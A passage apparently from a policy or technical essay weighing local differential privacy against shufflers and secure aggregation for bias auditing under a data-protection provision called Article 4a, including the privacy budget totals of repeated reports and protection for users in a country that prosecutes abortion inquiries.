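An operator that holds only noisy data still has a duty to examine bias. At ε = 1, it could use corrected estimates to compare two large groups, but might miss serious harm to a small one. It would then have to identify this gap in its data and find a way to address it. It is also unclear whether labels that are deliberately wrong 26.9% of the time are as free of errors as possible. The operator could argue that privacy requires the noise, and a regulator could reply that secure aggregation would have required much less noise.

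Article 4a could help the operator justify collecting more accurate data. A calculation like the earlier one for a 5% minority could show that noisy data are not good enough. But permission to use sensitive data does not give the operator access to data still on owners' phones, so the operator would have to collect them again by another method.

Because Article 4a bans access by other parties, an operator that relies on it cannot simply send an independent auditor a file of patients' ethnicities. Testing at the hospital or releasing only noisy totals seems easier to reconcile with the ban, although the article mentions neither method.

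### When purely local noise is still the right choice

Suppose the phone assistant has users in a country that prosecutes people for asking about abortion. Dividing the work among the operator, the shuffler and the cloud provider offers little protection if the government can pressure all three. The government might also force the operator to change the software on future phones, but it could not recover true answers from messages that phones have already randomized.

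Local noise also protects the data if the other systems are broken later. Encryption relies on limits to an attacker's computing power, and secure hardware relies on having no exploitable flaw. Someone who copies encrypted raw records today may be able to read them years later. A message randomized at ε = 1 will reveal no more in twenty years than it does now, apart from what an observer learns from other sources.

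This argument holds only if the total ε for everything the owner sends is small. A phone that sends a new report about the same data every day at ε = 4 reaches a total ε of 1,460 in a year, and its owner might be safer with a well-run shuffler. The phone's software also has to add the noise correctly, and the owner or someone she trusts needs to be able to check that it does.

With purely local noise, an auditor will miss some rare harms. That may be acceptable if a leak could send an owner to prison. But if the likely alternative is an honest hospital or a well-tested secure system, owners may lose more from undetected harm than they gain from the extra privacy.
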